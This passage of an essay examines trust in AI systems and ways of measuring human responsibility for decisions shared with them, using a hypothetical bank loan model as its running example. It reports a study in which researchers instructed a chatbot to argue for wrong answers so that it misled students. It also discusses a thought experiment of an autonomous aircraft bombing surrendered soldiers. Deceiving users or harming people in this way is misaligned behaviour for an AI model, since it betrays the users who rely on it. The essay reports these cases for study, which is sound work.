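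People can also rely on a system because of its status, without trusting it. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a difference in experience or rank so large that it stops people from speaking up. An officer may privately doubt the model but follow it because they see it as head office's choice.

### Experiments on reliance

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone, despite the hope that they would correct each other. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. Combining them brought gains when people outperformed the AI system and losses when the system outperformed people. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents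 update as new experiments appear, estimates the gap at 0.35 standard deviations.

The bank's model outperforms its officer overall, so the bank has reason to worry that combining them could make decisions worse. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of clinicians, most of them nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. If the loan officer did the same, he would keep 725 of the model's 870 correct recommendations and reverse 65 of its 130 mistakes. The total would be 790 correct decisions, fewer than either the model or the officer would make alone. Loan files are not clinical vignettes, but catching half of a good model's mistakes does little good if the officer also rejects a sixth of its correct answers.

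The clinicians did report less trust in the incorrect recommendations, so their attitudes were better calibrated than their behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe a similar gap in a study across several cultures. Participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they changed their judgements about equally in response to both.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people can learn when to rely on a system. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group.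 In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student about a question the student had been unsure of. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

In that last conversation, 95% of the students whose chatbot had always been right adopted its answer, as did 80% of those whose chatbot had been right half the time and 61% of those whose chatbot had always been wrong. Chance alone would have led to about 40%. Students were less likely to adopt the answer if their chatbot had made errors, but most still adopted it after four errors in a row. The students in this group had noticed the errors. When asked how often the chatbot had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it 5.6.

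Jones and colleagues report that people learned to follow a helpful assistant more than an unhelpful one only when they were told the correct answers. People who got this feedback went along with the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. People who didn't get it went along with the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. In the fourth experiment, which gave feedback, participants also went along with AI advisers more often than with human ones (83% compared with 65%).

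The bank's officer finds out how a loan turned out only if he approved it, and then only months or years later. If he follows every recommendation, about 45 of the 450 ordinary borrowers and 20 of the 50 unusual ones will default. Those defaults would show him that the model is weak on unusual applicants if the bank sorted them by type and told him the result. He also learns nothing about his own accuracy unless he records his judgement before he looks at the model's.

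*The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies of corporate credit rating in which feedback did change behaviour. In each of 30 rounds, participants made an estimate, saw an AI system's advice and could then revise. With experience, their first estimates moved closer to the system's and participants' accuracy rose, though their final answers still leaned towards their own first impressions. Those who moved further towards the advice made smaller errors. The advice in these tasks was evidently good, so relying on it more was better, which would not be true of the bank's unusual files.

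The same researchers sometimes showed participants the previous year's credit score as well. People were much more likely to follow the system when that score was close to its recommendation. This is sensible if the two figures come from different evidence, but at the bank both might come from the same incomplete credit file.

An officer who is unsure can also hold off on deciding, for example by asking for more documents. AI advice may make that less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had access to advice that was usually wrong. They stopped saying "I don't know", and their answers were more often incorrect, yet they were more confident in them. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants sought less advice, suspended judgement somewhat more and answered more accurately, but the payment removed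 only part of the effect. A bank that paid its officer for accuracy might get a similar partial improvement.

### Trust after a mistake

A model that is right 87% of the time makes 13 mistakes in every 100 files, so one mistake should hardly change an informed officer's opinion of it, but people often react more strongly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after an error even though the system was performing within its expected range. If one default led the officer to ignore the model, the bank's correct decisions would fall from 870 to 800.

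How much trust people lose when an AI system makes an error seems to depend on the size of the error. University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with more than 300 working adults. Researchers presented an AI system as highly competent or in neutral terms, then told participants that it had made no errors, minor errors or major ones. People tended to forgive minor errors, especially in a system presented as competent. After major errors, trust collapsed, and a favourable description did not restore it. The participants responded to imagined workplace scenarios, so the experiment does not show how long a real user would avoid the system.

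Distrust can also spread. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work on a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Distrust can be hard to reverse, too. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* reports two studies in which patients thought AI systems were less able than humans to learn from past mistakes. This belief may be false for a model that engineers retrain every year, but the patient or borrower cannot see the improvement.

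The person who uses the system also has a reputation to lose. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a simulated ultrasound scan for blood clots and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either two errors or none. Depending on the group, he checked his work in a reference book, asked an AI system to check it, or worked under an AI system that monitored him automatically. He corrected every error, and the scan always succeeded.

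Kim and colleagues combined the results with those of 157 people from an earlier experiment on academic advice, reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026). The human expert's errors lowered all eight ratings of him, including his perceived integrity and people's willingness to use him again, but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI system or in the pair as a team. The earlier experiment had also found that an adviser's errors reduced trust in him no matter how the AI system stepped in. People apparently judge the expert by his own work and give him little credit for being on a team that caught the mistake.

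Participants did rate the technician as more expert under automatic monitoring than when he used the book or asked the AI system for help, though this difference did not appear in academic advice. Kim and colleagues do not establish why. The AI system in their experiment never made a mistake, so the bank cannot learn from the results what the translator would think of an officer who followed bad advice. A loss of trust is also different from blame, which other experiments measure directly.

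None of these experiments measured how much people trusted the company that made the system. Jones and colleagues came closest by asking students why the chatbot had been wrong. Students whose chatbot had always been wrong gave a rating of 5.7 out of 7 to the possibility that it was mistaken and 5.9 to the possibility that somebody had told it to mislead them. The researchers had in fact told it to do so. People can evidently notice that a system is unreliable without knowing whether to doubt its competence or the intentions of whoever controls it.

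### The ladder of trust

If trust changes during the work, the division of functions could change too. Baber and colleagues propose a "ladder of trust", on which each member of a team of people and software agents moves up or down as the others learn more about it. Its place depends on capability, predictability and integrity. A member is capable if it has the skill to perform a function and is in the right place and free to do so at that moment. It is predictable to the extent that it is likely to succeed. It has integrity if it respects the team's values and the moral and legal limits on the task, even when these conflict with its own goals.

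Baber and colleagues compare roles by scoring an agent from 0 to 3 on each job. An agent gets 2 if it can do the job but not with complete reliability, and 1 if it can do only part of it. In their maze, the leader gets 3 for moving, 3 for communicating, 0 for helping team-mates and 0 for gathering tokens, a total of 6. An agent with no special role gets 9 because it can also free a team-mate from a trap. A second set of scores records how much support each agent can give the others.

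When team-mates distrust the most capable agent, Baber and colleagues would pass the job to the next most suitable one only if it is also likely to stay within the moral and legal limits. The bank could face the same choice. If its officers distrusted the model and ignored it, they would make 800 correct decisions. If they trusted a simpler scoring rule enough to follow it for ordinary applicants, and it was right about only 85% of them, the total would be 845. Correcting the officers' distrust would be better still, because using the stronger model on the same files gives 890.

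The scores are too coarse for a decision like this. On ordinary files the model is right 90% of the time and the officer 80%, so both get 2 because they can do the job, but not with complete reliability. Both would also get 2 on unusual files, where the officer is clearly better. The bank would have to use the actual probabilities of success, which belong under predictability.

Baber and colleagues have demonstrated the ladder only in their maze simulation. Their combined measure of trust rose and fell during the mission, but no person had to decide whether to trust a team-mate, and the researchers assigned the scores themselves. Abbass had earlier described a similar idea, in which software between the person and the machine takes functions away from a hacked machine or from a person who may be an impostor.

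### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

Some philosophers who distinguish trust from reliance deny that anyone can trust an AI system. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) gives two reasons. An AI system has no motives, so it cannot act out of goodwill towards a patient or treat her interests as part of its own. Trust also creates obligations, which an AI system cannot bear. A clinician who accepts a patient's trust takes on a duty to her, and she can blame the clinician for failing in that duty. If an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, it seems misguided to blame the system, and somebody else has to answer for the death.

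Trustworthiness requires more than a good record. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) recounts Ryan's example of a sexist boss who has done nothing inappropriate to his current female employees. They may find him reliable, but they would hardly call him trustworthy. An account of trust based only on past behaviour cannot distinguish him from a decent boss with the same record. Ryan concludes that AI systems can be reliable but lack everything else that makes a moral agent trustworthy.

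One reply is that people do trust AI systems, whatever philosophers say. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon", though they accept that whether an AI system is a suitable object of trust is a separate question. The study shows why psychologists need the concept of trust in AI, but a person can feel trust towards something unable to honour it.

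*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) offers a better reply, that people can trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or tested it. This fits the bank example, where the officer did not test the model himself and relies on colleagues who did. They could betray him in the full sense, for example by hiding the separate figures for unusual applicants. But the trust they would betray is trust in people, so the philosophers' main point still holds.

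*Not someone, but something* (2025) accepts that nobody can hold an AI system accountable as they would a clinician, but argues that the system can still earn trust if transparent design, institutional oversight and enforceable standards build in accountability. Here too, others answer for the system. It seems most accurate to say that the officer relies on the model and trusts, or distrusts, the people who vouch for it.

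The choice of word has practical consequences. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) warns that people who see intentions in an AI system may come to treat it as a moral agent, which obscures its developers' responsibility and may let them avoid answering for what they built. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) therefore recommends speaking of trust in relationships that AI mediates, and notes that many people affected by these systems have little choice or means of redress. The translator, for example, did not choose the model and may not know it exists.

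## Measuring the human's causal share in an outcome

An officer who relies heavily on the model contributes little to the bank's decisions. Measuring how little requires a definition of contribution, and researchers have proposed definitions that lead to very different results for the same refusal. Forward-looking measures estimate how much difference a person will make on average, while backward-looking measures identify who caused an outcome that has already happened. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, note that the first kind is useful for designing a system and the second for investigating a failure.

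### Entropy and the officer's share

In Douer and Meyer's ResQu model, the harder it is to predict a loan officer's choices from the loan model's recommendations, the larger his share of causal responsibility.

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how hard something is to predict. An outcome with probability *p* carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so heads on a fair coin carries one bit and a one-in-four event carries two. The entropy of X is the average surprise over all its possible outcomes:

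H(X) = Σ p(x) log<sub>2</sub>(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because you would usually guess right, and a two-headed coin has none. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains about X once you know Y.

Let X be the officer's choice and Y the model's recommendation. His share is then

H(X|Y) / H(X)

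The share is 0 if the recommendation completely determines his choice and 1 if the two are independent. The top line also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the entropy of the pair minus the entropy of the recommendation. (The preprint of Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, misprints the last term as H(X). That would give the uncertainty about the machine's output once you know the person's choice.)

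At the bank, the model recommends approving half the files, and the officer approves half under each of the rules below. H(X) is therefore one bit, and his share depends only on how often he disagrees with the model. If he decides alone on unusual files and follows the model on the rest, he disagrees on 44 files in 1,000. His share is then 0.044 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.044) + 0.956 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.956), or about 0.26.

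| Officer's rule | Disagreement with the model | Officer's share | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 0% | 0 | 870 |
| Decide alone only on unusual files | 4.4% | 0.26 | 890 |
| Ignore the model | 27.8% | 0.85 | 800 |

The officer with the largest share makes the most mistakes. If a regulator required every officer to have a share of at least one half, the bank would have to abandon the best of the three rules.

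The officer could also have a share of 0.26 without using good judgement. If he followed the model but reversed 4.4% of its recommendations at random, his share would still be 0.26, but he would make only about 837 correct decisions. If he reversed every recommendation, his share would fall to 0 because his choices would again be perfectly predictable, even though he would have changed every outcome and got 870 of them wrong. The formula also understates the independence of the officer who ignores the model. His share is 0.85 rather than 1 because he and the model both tend to approve people who will repay.

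The result also depends on what counts as the machine's part. In its general form, ResQu counts everything the machine has gathered, worked out and selected, not only its final recommendation. Suppose the software labels the unusual files and the officer decides those himself. His share is 0.99 on the 100 unusual files and 0 on the other 900, or about 0.10 overall. This seems fairer than the figure of 0.26, which included the sorting in his share, because the software now does that sorting. But the machine's part also includes choices by other people, such as the managers who set the cut-off score.

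An officer who can veto the model's decisions but never does has a causal share of 0, whether he studies every file and agrees each time or never opens one. If he would step in when a software fault made the model refuse everyone, an analyst could include such faults among the possible situations. His share would then rise only slightly above 0, because faults are rare and entropy depends on how often he changes a decision, not on how much harm he prevents.

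### The share a rational person would have

Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise, to predict the human's share before anyone has used a system. Each observation yields a reading, which tends to be higher for signals than for noise. The two ranges overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average reading for signals and the average for noise, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the threshold above which the observer reports a signal. It depends on how common signals are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

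A rational person with a warning system uses two thresholds, a lower one when the system reports a signal and a higher one when it does not. The more accurate the system, the further apart the thresholds should be, until the person's own reading hardly ever changes the decision.

Douer and Meyer apply this to a schematic weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not, leaving the final decision to an operator. In their main calculation, a fifth of the objects are targets, and the operator and the system's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. When the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, his share of responsibility falls below 20%. His share is close to zero when the system is more than three times as sensitive, and he is almost fully responsible when it is less than a third as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, his share is 40–60% when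 both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, since a poor system gives him little useful information.

The calculation gives the same result whether the system waits for the operator's approval or fires unless he aborts, because he has the same information in both cases. This depends on leaving time out of the calculation, and a real operator might have only seconds to abort. Douer and Meyer conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. The calculation supports this conclusion, at least where the person can add nothing to what the system already detects.

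An operator's causal share can rise when he and the system's designers have different values. If the system is three times as sensitive as the operator but uses a threshold more than ten times higher or lower than his, his share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A rational operator relies less on even a very accurate system if its designers were much less worried than he is about hitting civilians.

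On the same scale, the loan officer's sensitivity is about 1.7, and the model's is about 2.6 on ordinary files and 0.5 on unusual ones. The model is less than a third as sensitive as he is on unusual files, so a rational officer should decide those almost entirely by himself. On ordinary files he should usually follow the model, but always following it would ignore how sure he is, and a very strong impression of his own can outweigh its recommendation.

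### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

The weapon analysis assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the system is. In their 2019 experiments, Douer and Meyer tested how closely real people match the predictions. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played the role of quality inspector. They saw rectangles on a screen and judged from the length of each whether it stood for an intact item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed an automatic system's verdict. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

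Half the students had a sensitivity of only 1 because the lengths of the two kinds of item overlapped so much. The other half had a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked with a weak system and an accurate one, with 50 practice trials and 50 further trials on each. Douer and Meyer calculated the measured share from the students' choices. To measure felt responsibility, they asked the students how much they had relied on the system and how well they could have done without it.

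| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The weaker students should have left almost everything to the accurate system, but they overrated their ability and kept nearly half of the decision. Their sensitivity with the system's help was 2.0, below the 2.3 the system achieved alone, so they would have done better by always following its light. Here a larger human share went with worse results, as it does in the loan example.

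In the second experiment, 30 students with a sensitivity of 1 used two systems that both had a sensitivity of 2.3. One had a threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other had such a low threshold that it caught 99.6% of the defective items but gave false alarms for 65% of the intact ones. Douer and Meyer predicted that the students' causal share would be 12% with the matching system and 73% with the oversensitive one, and measured 43% and 85%. The students' felt responsibility was 2.3 with the matching system and 4.2 with the oversensitive one. As the theory predicts, the students relied less on a system whose designers seemed to have different priorities.

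Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. The model therefore ranks situations well, but its predicted share can still be off by more than 30 percentage points. The students' sense of their own responsibility also followed the measured shares closely, though it depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. Unlike the loan officer, the students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

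### Responsibility for a single past decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised dealing. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its internal risk systems. The bank's chief executive and the co-heads of its equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that proves correct. Many warning systems give so many false alarms that ignoring a warning may be sensible.

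If somebody has used a system many times, an investigator can calculate the ResQu share from the records, but only if conditions were stable. Suppose the officer ignored the model for six months and then followed every recommendation for the next six. His share was 0.85 in the first period and 0 in the second, but the pooled records would give 0.58, which matches neither period nor their average. Douer and Meyer recommend limiting the calculation to stable periods, or repeating it over time to see whether the result settles.

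No average can show what someone contributed to one particular decision, so they propose two further measures. One concerns the information behind the decision. The investigator works out how likely a signal was on three bases: the system's output alone, the person's own evidence alone, and the two combined as a rational person would combine them. The person's share is

D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, person)]

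where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how different two sets of probabilities are. In their example, the system's alert implies a 72% chance of a signal, the person's own evidence implies 1%, and the combination implies 8%. The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so the person supplied 79% of the information, even though the system is generally more sensitive.

The other measure is how reasonable the action was. It divides *e* to the power of the chosen action's expected value by *e* to the power of the best available action's expected value. A score of 1 means that no better action was available. The person in the example ignored the alert, but there was a signal. With the payoffs Douer and Meyer assume, ignoring the alert had an expected value of 7.6 and heeding it −8.4, so the decision scores 1 despite its bad result. The person would expect to be wrong in 8% of such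 cases.

Suppose the loan officer concluded from the translator's file that she would repay. The model's recommendation alone implies a 40% chance that she would, his reading alone 80%, and the two together 73%. By the first measure, his evidence should have supplied about 80% of the information. He refused her anyway, so he did not actually exercise that share.

His refusal scores 0.40 for reasonableness if a correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake −1, but 0.0001 if the bank records the same stakes as 10 and −10. The measure correctly identifies the better action in both cases, but the score for the worse one depends on the unit of value, so a court should hesitate to treat that score as a degree of fault.

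### Votes and vetoes

An older measure, from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, is based on what would have happened if people had acted differently. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for that person's action to make the difference. Anyone whose action was not a cause gets 0. When a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's degree is 1, since any of them could have changed the result. When the vote is 11–0, five others would have had to vote differently first, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

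Suppose the bank required approval from both the officer and a second reviewer, and both refused the translator. Neither could have got her the loan unless one other decision also changed, so each has a degree of 1/2. If only the officer had refused her, his degree would be 1 and the reviewer's 0. If both had approved a borrower who then defaulted, each could have prevented the loan, so each would have a degree of 1. The degrees therefore need not add up to 1. A bank could also lower them by requiring more approvals, since if ten people all refused the same applicant, each would have a degree of only 1/10.

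In the bank's actual process, the officer's click is final. He could have given the translator her loan by pressing the other button, so his degree of responsibility for refusing her is 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. If he follows every recommendation, his ResQu share is 0, because ResQu ignores the veto he never used. Douer and Meyer object that Chockler and Halpern's measure is deterministic and applies to one known set of actions, so it is of limited use to a designer who needs an average over many uncertain cases. That limitation matters little in an inquiry into a single refusal.

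People's judgements of responsibility fit Chockler and Halpern's measure fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado using a game in which groups counted triangles. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple test of whether one player could have changed the result.

Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame, which takes account of what a person knew. It is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later version, points out that a marksman who wrongly felt certain he had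 the live bullets would have a degree of blame of 1 by his own estimate.

The loan officer's degree of blame depends on which figures he has seen. If he knows only that the model is right 87% of the time, he should expect a 13% chance that the refusal he is about to confirm is wrong, so his degree of blame for a wrongful refusal is 0.13. If he knows the separate figures and recognises the translator's file as unusual, it is 0.40. Chockler and Halpern suggest that in legal arguments, what he should have known may matter more than what he did know. On that basis, the degree of blame would also be 0.40 for an officer who deleted the bank's memo unread.

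### Blameworthiness and its division

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) introduced a degree of blameworthiness. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin adapt it in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They define it as how much an action raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative, or zero if the action does not raise it. They reduce this figure if the action saved time or money. Among unusual applicants who would repay, the officer refuses 40% if he follows the model and 20% if he decides alone. Following the model therefore has a blameworthiness of 0.20 for those applicants, before any reduction for the time it saves him.

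Judging each person only by their own options can leave no one in a group to blame. If ten signatories all refuse the translator by habit, none of them could have changed the result alone, so each has a blameworthiness of zero, although together they could easily have approved her. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, therefore calculate the group's blameworthiness first. They then divide it among the members using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, and prove that this is the only division with certain desirable properties. The rule adds the members one at a time, records how much each addition changes the group's blameworthiness, and averages each member's results over every possible order.

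*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example with two self-driving cars approaching an icy junction. Car A has a 20% chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and car B has a 60% chance if it brakes. Neither brakes, and they crash. The chance of a crash would have been 20% if only A had braked, 60% if only B had, and 12% if both had.

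If both cars brake, the risk of a crash is 12%. A's failure to brake raises the risk from 12% to 60% if B brakes, and from 20% to 100% if B does not, an average rise of 64 percentage points. B's failure to brake raises it from 12% to 20% if A brakes, and from 60% to 100% if A does not, an average of 24 points. A's responsibility is therefore 0.64 and B's is 0.24. These add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 belongs to neither car because the ice made that much risk unavoidable. If both cars had braked and still crashed, neither would bear any responsibility.

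In the translator's case, the refusal required both the model's recommendation and the officer's habit of following it, so the Shapley value gives each half the responsibility. For the same refusal, the officer, who never reads a file, scores 0 on ResQu and 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

Qi and colleagues object that the Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. In the junction example, the more capable car bears more responsibility, but that seems right because it had the better chance of preventing the crash and didn't take it. The objection is stronger if an investigator adds up blame over a year, since an officer who handled twice as many files would receive more blame without being more careless.

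Qi and colleagues' own method is for systems in which a machine decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. An error is "inevitable" if the person deciding alone would have made it too, and "avoidable" if not. The person is responsible for inevitable errors in cases the machine flagged. The machine and whoever designed the flagging are responsible for all other errors. These include inevitable errors in cases the machine didn't flag, because Qi and colleagues think it should have asked for help whether or not help would have made a difference, so this part of the method applies a standard of conduct rather than measuring causes.

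They tried it on chest X-rays, with a strong neural network standing in for the doctor and a weaker one as the AI system. Of the 158 errors, the "doctor" was responsible only for the 2 that were inevitable and flagged. Another 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 73 were avoidable. The stand-in did not change its diagnosis after seeing the weaker network's, but a real doctor might, and could then get a flagged case wrong that he would have got right alone. The definition counts that error as avoidable, so the machine and the designer of the flagging would be held responsible, even though the machine had flagged the case. The loan officer's refusal of the translator would be the same kind of error if he would have approved her unaided.

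Suppose the bank's model decided all the ordinary files and flagged all the unusual ones for the officer. Of the 110 expected errors, he would answer for his 20. The model and its designers would answer for the other 90, of which 72 would count as avoidable because the officer would have decided those files correctly. But the bank cannot know in advance which 72 they are, and giving him all the ordinary files would avoid those errors but add 162 new ones. The best available policy may therefore still produce errors that somebody could have avoided in individual cases. Adopting this system instead of leaving everything to the officer scores zero on Qi and colleagues' measure of blameworthiness, since total errors fall from 200 to 110.

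### A causal share is not blame

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives a person had out of their definition of responsibility. In their example, President Truman was partly responsible in this sense for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed. Mu and Najib also say that they are not formalising moral responsibility. Better records would not settle it either. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a trace of who contributed what is evidence for a decision about accountability, but cannot determine whether a contribution was legitimate or who should answer for the harm. A court that divides damages according to comparative fault could likewise use a causal share as one piece of evidence.

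Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a case where the human's causal share did not match the blame. At an Israeli dairy, sensors in 30 milk tanks alert a control-room operator when a tank is empty, and he then starts an automatic wash. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and washing a full tank ruins the milk. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator thinks the tank is full, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being right. Going to look at the tank costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while the expected loss from washing without looking is about 11 shekels. The best policy is therefore always to obey the alert, and an operator who does so has a ResQu share of zero.

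The researchers described to five employees an incident in which an operator obeyed a false alert during a busy shift and the dairy lost 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the man had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held him fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed with them. The shift supervisor said the operator should have called his own supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. The calculation left out this option, which would have been much cheaper than climbing up to look. Even so, a call would have been worth only about 11 shekels if the operator suspected that the tank was full, and almost nothing otherwise.

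## Who is morally responsible when control and knowledge are divided

Whether the dairy operator's colleagues were right to hold him responsible depends on how much control he had and what he could have known. Sharing a decision with an AI system tends to divide both control and knowledge. At the bank, the loan officer makes the final click, his managers set his pace, and perhaps only the developers know how badly the model does on unusual applicants. Some philosophers conclude that a harm like the translator's refusal may be nobody's fault.

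### The responsibility-gap argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines. An operator who uses a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. Sometimes neither party is responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a sandstorm, we blame nobody and society bears the loss.

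Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns from pictures of the ground it has crossed. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that her method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias thinks this case is typical. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct each error, but she can only test a neural network from the outside. A system that keeps learning by trial and error is also bound to make mistakes. In his view, knowing how often it errs does not help, because an error rate cannot rule out a particular mistake. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

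In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. In any case, the more autonomous it is, the more it can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

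The two papers share an argument:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning system does in a particular case, or enough foresight of it.
3. The system itself is not a fitting target of blame.
4. So nobody is to blame, even when the harm seems to call for blame.

The bank's officer has the final say, unlike the commander. Sparrow thinks a version of the problem remains even then. A fighter pilot may rely on software to tell friend from foe. If the software is wrong, it is unclear whether we can hold the pilot responsible for firing.

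A responsibility gap can exist even if some people are partly to blame. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines it as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign under leading theories and the larger amount we should assign according to robust intuitions. The paper also reports Johannes Himmelreich's three conditions for a gap: something with at least minimal agency performs the act, nobody is responsible for it, and a human being who had done it would have been responsible. A flood leaves no responsibility gap because it has no agency.

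The last condition rules out many of the bank's errors too. An officer judging alone would refuse ten of the 50 creditworthy unusual applicants, mostly through honest misjudgement, and few people would blame him. If the model misjudged the translator in a similar way, there would be no gap in responsibility. A gap would arise only if the model had done something that would be blameworthy in a person, such as marking her down for her nationality, and nobody could have been expected to find out.

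### Whether an AI system can be responsible

Sparrow argues that a responsible agent must be one we could punish or reward, and that punishment requires suffering. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would therefore punish it only if it suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. But then we would have to mourn it as we mourn a soldier, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their commanders do not fully control them, but do not understand the moral weight of what they do.

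*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) agrees that present systems cannot be responsible but leaves open whether future ones could be. If a scientist replaced your neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, it would be hard to insist that no artificial thing could ever feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a system responsible, since dogs feel pain and we do not hold them responsible for knocking over a vase.

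A bank cannot suffer either, so anyone who thinks that blame requires the capacity to suffer, but that a bank can be to blame, has to explain why a model cannot. Perhaps the difference is that a penalty on a bank, unlike one on a model, reaches people who can feel it and change how the bank behaves.

Mälardalen University's *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?* describes a proposal by Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, Gianfranco Basti and Tobias Holstein to distribute responsibility among designers, companies, regulators, users and the AI systems themselves. One AI system would learn from people how to behave, and a second would check its conduct before it acts. The aim is to steer behaviour rather than to find a culprit. The systems would take on only tasks such as monitoring and checking, and the proposal expressly excludes moral and legal responsibility, so it does not answer the gap argument.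 People would also remain responsible for relying on these systems, though the word "share" may suggest that they lose whatever responsibility the machine takes on. If the bank installed a second model to look for prejudiced refusals and it missed one, the people who chose to rely on it would still have to answer for that choice.

### Responsibility for choosing to deploy

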